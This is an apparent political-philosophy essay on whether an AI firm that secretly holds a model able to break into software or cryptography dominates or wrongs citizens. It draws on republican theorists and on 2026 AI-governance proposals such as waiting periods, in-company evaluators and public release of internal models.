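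Anthropic and OpenAI faced a real version of this choice in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages, payments and passwords private as they cross the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

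Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal offices had announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies say these newer methods rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. They planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, having previously allowed several years.

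Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, adds that they did not say whether the discoveries break the standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. This determines whether anyone had gained power. If an attack would still take centuries, the companies had only moved closer to reading people's traffic, and citizens faced a risk of future domination. If an attack was practical, anyone with the method and the computers could read the messages of people who relied on the standards. The official statements suggest the first possibility but do not settle the question.

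The republican case for reporting such a discovery to the state is that the state can act on it. An agency that knows what two companies have found can watch for attacks of that kind, and it knows whom to question if one occurs. It can also press thousands of organisations to change their systems, which no company could do alone. Those changes will eventually stop anyone from using the attack, though they cannot protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

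A company that explains a mathematical weakness to a government still knows about it, so the government becomes one more agent that might exploit it for as long as the old cryptography remains in use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Roman republicans had separate words for the two dangers: *dominium* for domination by private parties and *imperium* for domination by the state. Telling the government makes it harder for the company to exercise *dominium* with impunity, but it also creates an opening for *imperium*.

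The opening is serious here because the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. He has no evidence that it did, and only people with access to classified information could say. The government does have a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but he thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, citizens had no rule to know about, and the case fails even Lovett's test. It also does badly on Pettit's, because someone whose messages remained exposed while officials preferred to wait could not tell whether this was bad luck under a fair procedure or indifference.

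Soghoian also understands that the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to further information if they spoke. The people best able to criticise the decision therefore could not do so in public.

### The case for keeping it secret

There were good reasons for secrecy. The weaknesses have always existed in the mathematics, so the companies did not create them and could not withdraw them. Publishing the method would have given it to criminals and hostile governments while most of the internet still used the old systems. This should matter to a republican because domination depends on who is able to interfere, and a published attack subjects people to more powers than a temporary secret between two companies and a government does.

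Anthropic's record suggests that it does not habitually keep such things secret. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which it published in July 2026, described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing findings that threaten nobody while withholding those that might expose millions of people is sensible, and close to what computer security specialists already do when they report a flaw privately and publish it once there is a fix.

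The value of secrecy depends on how soon others will find the same thing. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third could. The companies defend their research by quoting the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her warning also implies that silence has limited value. If an adversary is a year behind, secrecy gives defenders a year, which they can use only if they know what to replace.

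Secrecy also caused problems. Soghoian describes respected specialists drawing different conclusions from hints. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main families of encryption on the web were affected. A former NSA official said that people were reading too much into the announcements. Another expert inferred from the NSA's list of methods to remove that the problem lay in a widely used kind of elliptic-curve cryptography. Attackers can make such inferences as easily as defenders. Soghoian fears that a rush to replace critical systems, without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000, would cause failures.

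The security argument therefore supports withholding the method until most people are safe, but it gives much weaker support to secrecy about who decides, by what rule and for how long. A government could publish a rule that it will reveal every such weakness after a fixed period unless a court or a legislative committee agrees to an extension, and attackers would learn nothing useful from the rule. The argument gives even weaker support to the standard firm's secrecy. Its managers haven't told any regulator, any court or the makers of the software their model can break into, so nobody is using the delay to fix the weaknesses.

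### Releasing the model or binding the firm

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit distinguished two broad ways to end domination. One is to make the parties' power more equal, so that each can defend itself. The other is to bring in an authority that takes away the stronger party's power to interfere at will. Two proposals from the end of 2026 roughly correspond to these.

Amodei outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and measures to control the overall pace of development. The speed limit would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, accepts the waiting period and would also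 require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor.

Without the rule, Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Releasing a model takes lawyers, safeguards, arrangements with cloud providers and training for tasks such as making slides, none of which helps with research. New releases may also anger people whose jobs they threaten, a reaction that secret research avoids. He thinks the rule would, among other benefits, alert the public and governments and prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading company.

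Patel answers the objection that some models are too dangerous to release by saying that such models are far too dangerous to build their own successors. He compares a company that thinks otherwise to someone who decides a pit bull is unsafe for the park and leaves it at home with the baby. The argument is good if the danger is that the model will misbehave, but weaker if the danger is that strangers will misuse it, since a company can screen its own staff more easily than the public. Patel says that if a company's safeguards are not good enough to catch misuse, it cannot trust them to catch a misbehaving model either.

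The standard firm uses its model for internal research, so the rule would force it to stop that research or release the model. But releasing it would not make power equal. Patel wants released models to have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and allows that they might refuse to do advanced AI research. The public would get a restricted version, while the firm kept the means to remove the restrictions. The rule would also let a firm that did no AI research with its model keep it secret for years, even though the firm could use it to break into people's computers.

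Releasing the model without safeguards would leave people more vulnerable to hacking, although it would come closer to equality. If everyone could read everyone else's messages, nobody would have an advantage, but each person would be exposed to millions of others. Equal power protects people when it lets them defend themselves, and being able to attack others does not stop them from attacking you. Release works better against a monopoly on persuasion or expertise, because people can use a public model to check a private one's output.

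Legislation like Amodei's addresses the firm's power, or at least its ability to use that power with impunity. Evaluators inside the company could discover a hidden model and see what the staff were doing with it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but voluntarily, so they are there by its permission. A statutory right of entry would make them an outside check, even if their work stayed the same, though much would still depend on what they were free to report and to whom. Patel's condition also needs a statute and inspectors, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether a company was secretly using a model for research during the waiting period.

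Karpf's objection applies here in a modified form. There is reason for suspicion when the head of a leading company proposes rules for his industry, but his interest in a good rule doesn't make it worse. The test for a republican is whether a legislature can change the rule against the company's wishes. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei himself warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves. Federal legislation had largely stalled, though Stanton saw a better chance once Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed.

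Lovett's view would support Amodei's proposals, perhaps without Patel's addition. On that view, citizens need not know which models exist if inspectors reliably enforce a public rule against using the model on outsiders. On Pettit's view, citizens also need enough information to challenge the inspectors, and public release would supply some of it. For models too dangerous to release, regular public reports on their existence and general abilities could supply part of that information instead.

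A further remedy is to make the targets harder to attack. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) paired duties on developers with investment in making cyber and biological attacks harder to carry out. Better-protected software reduces what every firm can do, including firms unknown to inspectors, and it does not depend on anyone detecting an offence. But defenders can repair only the flaws they can find. If the firm's model were a year ahead of theirs, some flaws would remain until the firm told them where to look.

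## Whether the argument condemns every strong person or firm

The first two premises condemn the firm for what it could do, but most people could do something terrible to somebody. A strong man could break his neighbour's arm, and a nurse could poison a patient. If unused power is enough for domination, these people seem to be dominators too, and a condition that exists everywhere is hardly worth complaining about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination", a phrase it traces to the philosopher Christopher McCammon. The objection concerns powers that one person or company already has, whereas Simpson's story of the three masters depends on people ganging up.

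One response accepts that domination is everywhere but denies that this makes it trivial. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, argues that domination varies in intensity. The threat of robbery may never disappear, but people can still make plans and carry them out, whereas a slave's plans always need the master's permission. On this view, republicans should try to minimise domination and should not expect to abolish it. The firm is hard to place on Blunt's scale, because a citizen within reach of the model can plan her career as freely as before, yet the firm could wreck that career in an afternoon. Comparing the firm with powerful people who also do no harm helps to place it.

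### Harmless people with great power

Matthew Kramer's gentle giant could overpower his neighbours but prefers to be left alone. Pettit's definition seems to make him a dominator, because the neighbours are safe only while his preferences stay the same. Many people would find this odd. That may be partly because they are reluctant to blame a man for his size, but Pettit's theory does not require anyone to blame him. Otherwise, how odd the verdict is depends on how strong he is. If six police officers could subdue him, he is much like any other strong man. If nobody could, only his temperament protects the neighbours, and he begins to resemble the kindly master. The firm falls between these cases, because its managers could not resist arrest but might do a good deal of damage before the police had any reason to come.

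The political scientist Ian Shapiro uses a different case to suggest that character matters. A playground bully could beat up any of the smaller children, but everyone knows that he beats up only black children. It sounds wrong to say that he dominates the white children equally. If his dispositions make the difference, then managers who are disposed to harm nobody may dominate nobody. A republican can reply that the black children are worse off because the bully actually hurts and frightens them. The white children may still depend on his will, as they would discover if his prejudices changed.

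Carers raise a different difficulty, because they could also harm the people they look after. Costa's point about penalties for abuse covers much of it, but the patient also needs the carer to be close enough to do harm, since anyone who can clean a wound can also infect it. A firm might defend its model in a similar way, because the skill that finds a flaw in software also helps to repair it. This would be a fair defence of Anthropic's work with its partners, who used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems. But the standard firm repairs nothing for outsiders, so they are exposed to its model and get no protection from it.

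The republican view looks more plausible when applied to an armed neighbour. Blunt distinguishes power that comes from a person's own resources from power that comes from a social institution, such as a slave-owner's. To illustrate the first kind, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes two neighbours, one with a huge stockpile of weapons and the other with none. The entry treats the unarmed neighbour's complaint of being vulnerable to the other's whims as reasonable, and few people would call it absurd. The firm resembles the armed neighbour more than the giant, because it built its power deliberately and could give it up.

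The complaint about a neighbour's stockpile of guns owes some of its force to suspicion about why he wants so many. People would probably worry less if they knew he was a harmless collector, and a defender of non-interference would say that they had been objecting to the risk all along. A general-purpose AI model also has many innocent uses, so owning one is weaker evidence of bad intentions than owning a hundred rifles.

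Richardson's secret tyre-slasher, who could be any neighbour, resembles the firm because he would probably get away with it. Pettit can answer that people do not need protection against trivial penalties, but that does not meet Richardson's other objection, cited in Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), that a kidnapper does not dominate every potential victim, since that might include everybody. A better answer is that the police investigate kidnappings much harder than slashed tyres, so somebody who could get away with slashing tyres would probably not get away with kidnapping. A firm with a hidden lead may be an exception, because it could do serious harm to people's lives with something like the tyre-slasher's chance of getting away with it.

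A republican need not say that the Columbus in Katz's example, who never lands, dominated two continents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the example suggests that domination consists in the harm that Europeans actually did. But as Gädeke explains, Pettit requires a capacity that is more or less ready for use, so a villain who has left his gun at home does not dominate the people in the park. A few ships could have raided a coastal village, but the conquest took many later expeditions, thousands of settlers and epidemics that nobody commanded. Most of the inhabitants therefore faced only a risk of future domination. The standard firm, by contrast, has already finished its model, which can reach people anywhere with an internet connection.

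### Deterrence by law

Republicans may not be able to use the obvious explanation of why most strong people do not dominate their neighbours, which is that police and courts restrain them. In *Revising republican liberty* (2015), Kirby compares a gentle giant, who could attack others but has no interest in doing so, with a criminal whom the law deters. Kirby argues that Pettit and Skinner cannot consistently hold both that a mere capacity to interfere makes other people unfree and that deterrence makes them freer. The deterred criminal can still attack, and like the giant he holds back because of what he wants.

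Republicans can avoid the contradiction by describing the power more narrowly, as the power to interfere "with impunity" or "at little cost", to use phrases of Pettit's that Gädeke collects. The criminal has lost that power, because he would still face prison if he came to hate his neighbour. The giant has it if nobody could punish him, since only his gentleness makes him reluctant. On this reading, the standard firm dominates people to the extent that it could escape detection, as it probably could after a quiet intrusion.

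Kirby proposes a different repair, on which people are unfree when someone can arbitrarily decide the rules about interference. An absolute monarch has this power, but a burglar does not, however good he is at avoiding the police. This would mostly clear the firm, because its managers can break the law against hacking but cannot change it. The verdict is less clear if no statute limits what a company may do with a very persuasive model. The firm's own policy may then be the only rule, and its managers can rewrite it whenever they like. People subject to that policy could fairly say that they are unfree in Kirby's sense.

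### A relationship that is hard to leave

Lovett's 2010 theory does not count many strangers as dominators because it requires a social relationship between the dominator and the dominated. Blunt explains that what each party does must depend to some extent on what the other does. The weaker party must also be unable to leave without unreasonable hardship. An employee who could find an equally good job tomorrow depends very little on her present employer, even if he can dismiss her at will.

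These conditions exclude Katz's Columbus, who has no dealings with the people on the shore. They may also exclude the giant, if he lives alone in the hills and nobody takes account of him. They are less likely to exclude the neighbour with the stockpile, because people will hesitate to complain about his hedge.

The standard firm meets only one of the two conditions. People outside the firm do nothing differently because of its model, and many have no dealings with the firm at all. Its customers do have a relationship with it, but that relationship concerns subscriptions and has little to do with the secret model's reach. Yet anyone who wanted to get beyond that reach would have to give up their phone, email and online banking, which would be harder than leaving most jobs. Lovett required both conditions, so on a strict reading of his earlier theory, the firm's lead does not count as domination.

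This result casts some doubt on the first condition. Under that condition, a stranger who secretly copied your house key would not dominate you either. A relationship matters most when it is the source of the power, as it is for a husband or an employer. A burglar with a key has power over you without any relationship, and so does a firm that can break into your computer.

Lovett has since dropped another of his conditions, that the dominator must be more powerful than the dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes the change to an argument by Andreas Schmidt, who describes two equally matched gunslingers in a place without law. Whichever draws first can kill the other, so each lives at the other's mercy. Without the condition, more relationships count as domination, which makes the original objection harder to answer. The change also implies that two firms with equally strong secret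 models could dominate each other as well as everyone else.

### The power to impose one's will

McCammon tries to limit domination to serious cases by asking what a power can be used to do. On his account, dominators have a power suited to coercion, one that justifies confidence that they can replace another person's will with their own, whatever that person's reasons for resisting. A slave-owner can do this by making refusal cost more than obedience, even when obedience is almost unbearable. Someone who can take the last seat in a café has no such power over other customers. A pickpocket has little of it because, as Richardson observed, the crime lies in what he does to the victim rather than in what he makes the victim do.

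Breaking into someone's email is at first more like picking a pocket than imposing one's will. It becomes a way of imposing one's will when the intruder can punish the victim for disobeying. A firm that could empty a woman's savings, lock her out of her work and publish her messages could force her to do many things she would otherwise refuse. How confident it could be of success depends on how well her accounts are protected.

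Persuasion mostly fails McCammon's test, because people can leave a conversation and its effect on their opinions tends to fade. Under that test, what the firm could do to people's accounts makes it dominate those whose money, work and secrets are exposed online, but its ability to argue with them does not.

### Whether a mugger dominates

Gädeke proposes the limit that helps the firm most. She begins with a mugger who points a gun at somebody walking through a park. Pettit counts the mugger as a dominator, but Gädeke asks whom he dominates. If it is everyone he could shoot, that seems to include a man sunbathing on the grass who has not noticed him. If it is only the person at gunpoint, what matters is the mugger's interference, and the idea of domination adds nothing. Pettit's requirement that dominators know about their power rules out victims the mugger has not seen, but Gädeke thinks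 the difficulty remains. The requirement would not help the firm anyway, because its managers know that almost everyone with a phone is within reach.

Gädeke's solution is that domination requires a background of unequal standing. She imagines a society where people regard rape as part of flirting and the courts almost never convict. A man's power over women there does not depend on luck, because he will go unpunished even if witnesses turn up or someone calls the police. In a society of equals, a rapist can succeed only while nobody is there to stop him. Gädeke calls this an opportunistic power and denies that it is domination, although it may be objectionable for other reasons. So in a society that tolerates the mugging of women, a mugger dominates the women he has noticed, but an ordinary criminal who has merely evaded the police does not dominate anyone, even though he threatens everybody.

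The standard firm looks much like the clever criminal. Its advantage is technical, it does not rely on anyone regarding outsiders as inferior, and the courts would punish its managers if the police caught them. But Gädeke also says that domination is endemic in a state of nature, because the lack of institutions systematically favours the forceful. If the law cannot discover or stop a company with such a model, a small part of an otherwise lawful society may resemble a state of nature. Gädeke would want to know how this gap in the law arose. An absence of police in poor neighbourhoods that suffer racial discrimination is part of a pattern of domination. A gap that appeared because technology moved faster than legislators may not be part of one, but a gap that companies lobbied to keep open would be a better candidate.

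Gädeke also sets aside a case that may matter here, a god or an alien too powerful for humans to control, because she thinks of domination as a social practice between humans. Among humans, she argues, nobody acquires such robust power unless others at least tacitly allow it by failing to constrain it. The firm's managers are human, but their model might make them much less dependent on cooperation than other people are. It is also hard to say that legislators tacitly allow a power they have never heard of. The more a company can do without outsiders' help or knowledge, the less Gädeke's assumption applies to it.

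Pettit holds that someone who generally has little power can still dominate by exploiting a chance opportunity. Gädeke objects that this makes non-domination hard to distinguish from interference merely being unlikely. Even the best institutions cannot prevent every assault, so if every mugger dominates, institutions seem only to improve people's odds of avoiding interference, which liberals already wanted. Pettit can answer that institutions also deny muggers impunity. Gädeke adds that, in a racist and sexist society, Pettit's view makes a white man mugging a black woman look just like a black woman mugging a white man. Pettit can reply that both victims are dominated during the robbery, but the black woman remains subject to other people's power afterward.

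Gädeke's own view has trouble with secret captivity. Blunt objects that theories requiring official recognition leave out people trapped in debt to smugglers or sold into the sex trade, whose condition is slavery in all but law. Gädeke can include many of these victims, since she counts informal norms as well as laws. But suppose a kidnapper holds someone in a cellar for years, in a town where everybody would be horrified and the police search diligently. Gädeke regards an enduring kidnapping as a borderline case, and asks why the neighbours and the police failed to notice. If they failed only because the cellar was soundproof, the captive still seems as much under another person's will as any slave. The standard firm has done nothing comparable to its potential victims, but its power also survives because nobody knows about it.

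### Which limits release the firm

Pettit's restriction to the basic liberties excludes very little that matters here. It excludes cases about café seats, perhaps slashed tyres, and a firm whose lead is in composing music. The argument still applies to the giant, who could stop people from moving about, and to the standard firm, which could interfere with their speech, friendships and property. The table applies all the proposed limits to the standard case.

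| Proposed limit | Does the firm dominate? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The power carries impunity (Pettit) | Yes, for quiet intrusions | Victims may never notice, and nobody suspects the firm |
| The power is one of setting the rules (Kirby) | Mostly no | Managers can break the criminal law but not change it |
| The parties have a social relationship (Lovett, 2010) | Probably no | Outsiders do nothing differently because of the model |
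| The weaker party cannot easily leave (Lovett, 2010) | Yes | Getting out of reach means giving up ordinary digital life |
| The power can impose the holder's will (McCammon) | Yes, for the most exposed people | Control of accounts makes coercion possible, while persuasion rarely does |
| Norms give the parties unequal status (Gädeke) | No, unless the gap in the law is itself part of such a structure | The advantage is technical and does not depend on anyone's inferior standing |
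| The power affects basic liberties (Pettit) | Yes | It extends to speech, association and property |

The firm does not count as dominating anyone under the limits that depend on something beyond its ability to interfere and get away with it. These limits can also exclude people whom most of us would want to condemn, such as the stranger with the copied key. That does not refute them, since a theorist who mainly wants to explain sexism and racism may prefer to keep "domination" for those and call the firm dangerous. But premise 2 would then fail for the standard firm, and the case against it would have to rest on something other than non-domination.

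### A large company, a bank and a security researcher

Republicans think ordinary companies can dominate people. Pettit lists the relation between corporations and consumers among those where one side can have nearly unlimited power to interfere. But size alone does not give a company that power. A supermarket chain with 100,000 employees has no practical way to read a stranger's letters. A much smaller group can have more power within its own field. In Pettit's example, lifeguards would dominate the people on their beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

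A company that writes the software for most people's phones is a harder case. It could send out an update that copied everyone's messages, which would be more reliable than breaking in. Like the standard firm, it could do this tomorrow, and its users depend partly on its managers' restraint. However, users know the company has this power, independent researchers can examine its updates, and the company would be the first suspect. These checks are imperfect, so a republican should probably say that the company dominates its users to some extent. That conclusion isn't absurd, and critics of technology companies often say much the same.

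Banks show that great power need not involve much domination. A bank controls its customers' money more directly than the standard firm does, but its staff cannot easily steal a deposit without leaving records for auditors and regulators to find. Customers can check their balances, and a court can order the bank to repay them. If the bank could close any account without giving a reason, the republican complaint would apply to that power, because customers would depend on the bank's goodwill to keep their accounts.

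The closest ordinary comparison is a security researcher who has found a flaw in widely used software and told nobody. The researcher could break into many strangers' computers, and those people don't know it. If the attack is ready to use and the researcher could probably escape detection, Pettit's theory implies that the researcher temporarily dominates them. Security specialists might resent that description, but their usual practice of reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker is consistent with the theory, because the power to exploit the flaw then usually does not last long. A researcher who kept a working attack for years would be much harder to defend, even without ever using it.

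Once the maker repairs the flaw, the researcher has no more power over the software's users than before finding it, but the standard firm's model can look for another flaw. A republican can accept that the researcher dominates people and still consider the firm's domination much more serious, because it could affect far more people and would last as long as the lead did.

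## Whether the firm wrongs citizens by holding the lead

Suppose the firm does dominate the people its model can reach. Premise 5 is that it thereby wrongs them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers on domination more often assume its injustice than explain it, probably because their main examples, such as slavery, are plainly unjust for other reasons too. The standard firm does none of the other things that make slavery unjust, so Premise 5 needs an argument in its case.

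### Bad situations, complaints and wrongs

If a rockfall blocks the only road out of a village, the villagers are badly off, but nobody has mistreated them. If the county has the machinery to clear the road and doesn't use it, they have a complaint against the county, because it ought to clear the road even though it didn't cause the rockfall. If a quarry owner caused the rockfall by careless blasting, the owner has wronged them. Premise 5 requires a wrong in this last sense, something one agent does to another.

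Pettit holds that people who are dominated always have grounds for complaint, even when there is no offender. Some people are born with a limited capacity to earn a living, and others lose their livelihood when a new technology makes their skills redundant. Either misfortune can occur without anyone intending it and still drive people into contracts that put them at an employer's mercy. They can complain to the state, which could prevent this with welfare laws. They can also complain to it about inadequate laws on families, employment or corporate power. Pettit warns against the "moralistic temptation" to turn every complaint into an indictment, because politics should be about understanding and rebuilding institutions rather than censuring wrongdoers.

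Citizens in the standard case have a complaint that does not depend on the firm's conduct. Their legislators have never heard of its model, but by late 2026 any legislator could have read that AI companies hold stronger models than they sell. A law requiring companies to report such models was an obvious remedy.

Pettit also accepts that in many cases it is right to identify and indict an offender, and the firm may be one of them. No one has the kind of power over a redundant worker that the managers have over the people within the model's reach. The managers trained the model, know what it can do and could delete it. They are closer to slave-owners than to Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play. Torvald's power came from laws he had not written and could not repeal, whereas, as Lovett and Pettit remark, no one had to own slaves.

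### A goal or a right

How easily the firm can answer the accusation that it wrongs citizens depends on whether non-domination is a goal to promote or a right to respect. Pettit is a consequentialist, so he judges actions and institutions by how well they serve the good overall. Lovett and Pettit want social structures that maximise the non-domination people can expect to enjoy. On this approach, dominating people does not by itself show that the firm acts wrongly, because the alternatives might be worse. Suppose two firms have equally strong secret models that can each reach the same ten million people. If one firm deletes its model, all ten million remain under the other's power. If the deleted model was also the only thing that could detect the other firm's attacks, they are worse off.

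If people have a right not to be dominated, it is harder for the firm to excuse itself by pointing to the total. Rainer Forst defends a republicanism based on such a right, notably in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* (Forst 2013). According to Pettit (2024), in *On Rainer Forst's Kantian Republicanism*, Forst starts from each person's right to justification for how others treat them. The reasons must be reciprocal, so nobody may make a claim that they deny to others, and general, so everyone affected must be able to share them. The stronger party must also justify its conduct to the people concerned, who judge the reasons in dialogue with it, rather than simply satisfy itself that the conduct is justifiable.

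The standard firm does badly by these criteria. Its managers may have excellent reasons for keeping the model, but they have not offered them to anyone. They would probably object if a rival secretly acquired the same power over them, in which case they are claiming a privilege they would deny to others.

However, the right may not cover the firm. In one formulation, Forst describes it as a right not to be subjected to "a normative order" that cannot be justified to you as a free and equal person. A normative order is roughly a system of laws and norms, and a model in a data centre is not one. The law that lets a company secretly own such a model is part of one, but a complaint about that law is again a complaint against the state. Pettit also quotes a broader formulation, that no "political or social relations" should exist without adequate justification to those involved. This would cover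 the firm if being within reach of a stranger's model is a social relation, but that is disputed for the same reasons as Lovett's requirement of a relationship.

Pettit thinks his view is close to Forst's. He treats mutual respect as a good, but a very demanding one, since it requires people to renounce certain ways of treating one another in a wide range of circumstances, even when this is inconvenient. Forst objects that nothing could outweigh a person's basic moral status. Pettit replies that anyone might allow an exception to avert a catastrophe, such as the death of millions, whether they regard respect as a right or a good. He also regards their disagreement about the word "arbitrary" as verbal. Forst calls a power arbitrary when it cannot be justified to the people under it, while Pettit calls it arbitrary when its holder can use it at will. Pettit believes they agree that such a power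 is unjustifiable because it puts someone else in charge.

The two definitions could lead to different conclusions about the firm. Suppose the managers explained their position to everyone, and everyone reasonable accepted that nobody else could safely hold the model for now. By Pettit's definition, the firm would still dominate people, because it could do as it liked with them. By Forst's, it apparently would not, unless he holds that no power of this kind could ever be justified.

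### The stranger in your bed

An example in Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) shows that someone can wrong you without harming you, though many people will doubt that a firm can wrong anyone by leaving them alone. While you are out, a stranger opens your door with burglary keys that do not damage the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas, and he leaves everything clean. You lose nothing and may never find out, but most people think that he has wronged you.

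Ripstein's *Authority and Coercion* explains such wrongs through Kant's idea that being free means not being subject to another person's choice. Your means include your body and belongings, and others can interfere with your freedom by taking your means away, using them for their own ends, or making you pursue ends you do not share. Someone who searches your home for his own purposes therefore violates your freedom even if he breaks nothing, as does the stranger who uses your bed.

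The firm has used nothing that belongs to the people it could attack, except perhaps their writing as training data. An objection to that would apply equally to a weak model that everyone can use. In the burglary example, the firm is like someone who has made the keys but has not entered a house.

Ripstein sometimes describes unfreedom more broadly, writing that "if you can use my means without my consent, I am also unfree", and he agrees with republicans that a benevolent master's slave is unfree. If "can" refers to ability, the firm makes people unfree by making the keys. But a master could use his slave's labour because the law entitled him to, and no law entitles the firm to read anybody's messages. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, reads Ripstein's later work as treating trespass as a violation of the owner's authority to decide what other people may do with a thing. The stranger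 ignores that authority. The firm has so far respected it, since it has not overridden anyone's refusal. People have no assurance that it will go on respecting their authority, but an account of trespass does not by itself show that withholding that assurance is a wrong.

The example also raises the question of why harmless trespass is wrong at all. Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, denies that people's sovereignty over their own affairs can be the only basis for criminal prohibitions, partly because the law must also protect people who lack the capacity for it. He concludes that a sound principle would draw on both harm and sovereignty. David Owens proposes instead that people have an interest in certain acts counting as wrongs unless they consent. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, thinks this explains very little. Suppose Sally claims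 that a man wrongs someone on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme. She cannot support this just by saying that the person has an interest in his not singing. She has to show how the singing could make that person's life go worse.

Healey prefers an explanation based on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. You could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone use your bed whenever they liked, because you have interests in privacy and in running your own life. You may therefore legitimately expect people to stay out. The stranger wrongs you by breaking that expectation, even if he sets back none of your interests on this occasion.

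Healey does not discuss the firm, but this account can be extended to it. People have strong reasons to reject a principle that lets anyone secretly hold the means to enter everybody's devices on condition that they never use them, since people could neither protect themselves nor find out whether the holder was keeping to the condition. A ban on holding such means would also be easy to reject, because locksmiths and security researchers need them to do useful work. A principle that allowed people to hold such means only if they told some responsible body and accepted outside checks would be much harder to reject. If that is the right principle, the firm can wrong people without touching anything of theirs, and whether it does depends on how it acquired the lead and what it has done since.

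### Building the lead

The people whose accounts the firm can now enter had no say in whether it trained its model. Someone who digs a pit beside a public path is responsible for it before anyone falls in. If the managers expected the model to be able to break into most software, they knowingly created a power over strangers, which seems worse than acquiring one by accident.

One objection is that an unfinished model poses only a risk of domination, and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A rule against making anything that might later give its maker power over others would forbid a great deal of ordinary research. It would also conflict with Ripstein's principle that people may use their own means for their own purposes as far as this is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else.

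The objection is stronger when the firm gains its lead by luck. A firm might train a model to design proteins and then discover that it is extraordinarily good at hacking. It could also gain a lead by doing nothing, if its rivals went bankrupt and the defensive tools they sold disappeared with them. Pettit requires only that a dominator have the power and know about it, so in both cases domination could begin without a wrongful act. Nobody should blame the managers for what they discover, just as nobody should blame someone who opens an inherited desk and finds the neighbours' keys, but it is fair to judge the managers on what they do next.

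A blameless firm would therefore prepare for unwelcome discoveries by testing the model during training and deciding beforehand whom to tell if the results were alarming. It would not start training if it had no way to contain the finished model. A firm that expected a dangerous ability, or deliberately avoided looking for one, cannot claim that it acquired the ability by luck.

### Keeping it

The managers could delete the model on any day, so they keep choosing to hold it. They may say that the model is safe with them. In a note on the criminal law, Tadros considers Douglas Husak's view that people should be guilty of possessing a dangerous weapon only if they are at least negligent about its use. Tadros points out that someone who has a weapon fully under control is not negligent, and asks whether the law would then have to permit even private nuclear weapons. Few people would accept that,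 but they may be objecting to the risk, since nobody believes that a private owner's control could be perfect. The example supports a republican only to the extent that people would still object if they were sure the bomb would never go off.

The best reason for keeping the model is that deleting it might do no good, or might do harm. The firm would still have its staff, computers and method, and could train the model again. Deletion could do harm if, for example, a hostile group will have an equally strong model in three months and only the firm's model can find and repair enough flaws before then. Deleting the model would then leave people exposed to attack, while releasing it would give the hostile group the same capability three months early.

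If non-domination is a goal, the firm should keep the model. If it is a right, the firm may be justified in keeping the model and still owe something to the people under its power. *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* contrasts two shootings. Shooting an innocent bystander in the leg to save a million lives infringes the bystander's right, but shooting a murderous attacker in the leg when nothing else would stop him infringes none of his rights. The people within the model's reach resemble the bystander, since they have done nothing to weaken their claims. We would expect the shooter to explain himself to the bystander and pay for a doctor. The firm would similarly owe people an explanation and a serious effort to end its power over them.

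Slave-owners also said they could not safely give up their power. Thomas Jefferson wrote of slavery in 1820 that Americans had the wolf by the ear and could neither hold him nor safely let him go. Such a claim can be sincere and even true, but a person who profits from keeping the power is badly placed to judge it. Forst's demand that the people affected assess the reasons is useful here, or at least the weaker demand that somebody other than the firm assess them.

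A blameless firm would delete a model it could safely do without, or remove the abilities that threaten people if it reliably could. If it claimed it had to keep the model or those abilities, it would let outsiders test the claim and review it at fixed dates. It would also use the model for the purpose that justified keeping it. The standard firm could not use the hostile group as an excuse, because it uses its model for its own research and repairs nobody's software.

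### Concealing it

Concealment prevents people from exercising the right Forst describes, because they cannot ask the firm to justify a power they have never heard of. It creates a similar problem for Pettit. Forst complains that Pettit's republicanism merely shelters people and gives them no active role. Pettit replies that the eyeball test lets weaker people say for themselves whether they have good reason to fear the wealthier or better connected, and that their testimony should lead to reform. But as long as the firm keeps its secret, the people whose judgement matters most will give the wrong answer. The schoolteacher who argued with one of the firm's managers at a party, for example, would testify that she had nothing to fear.

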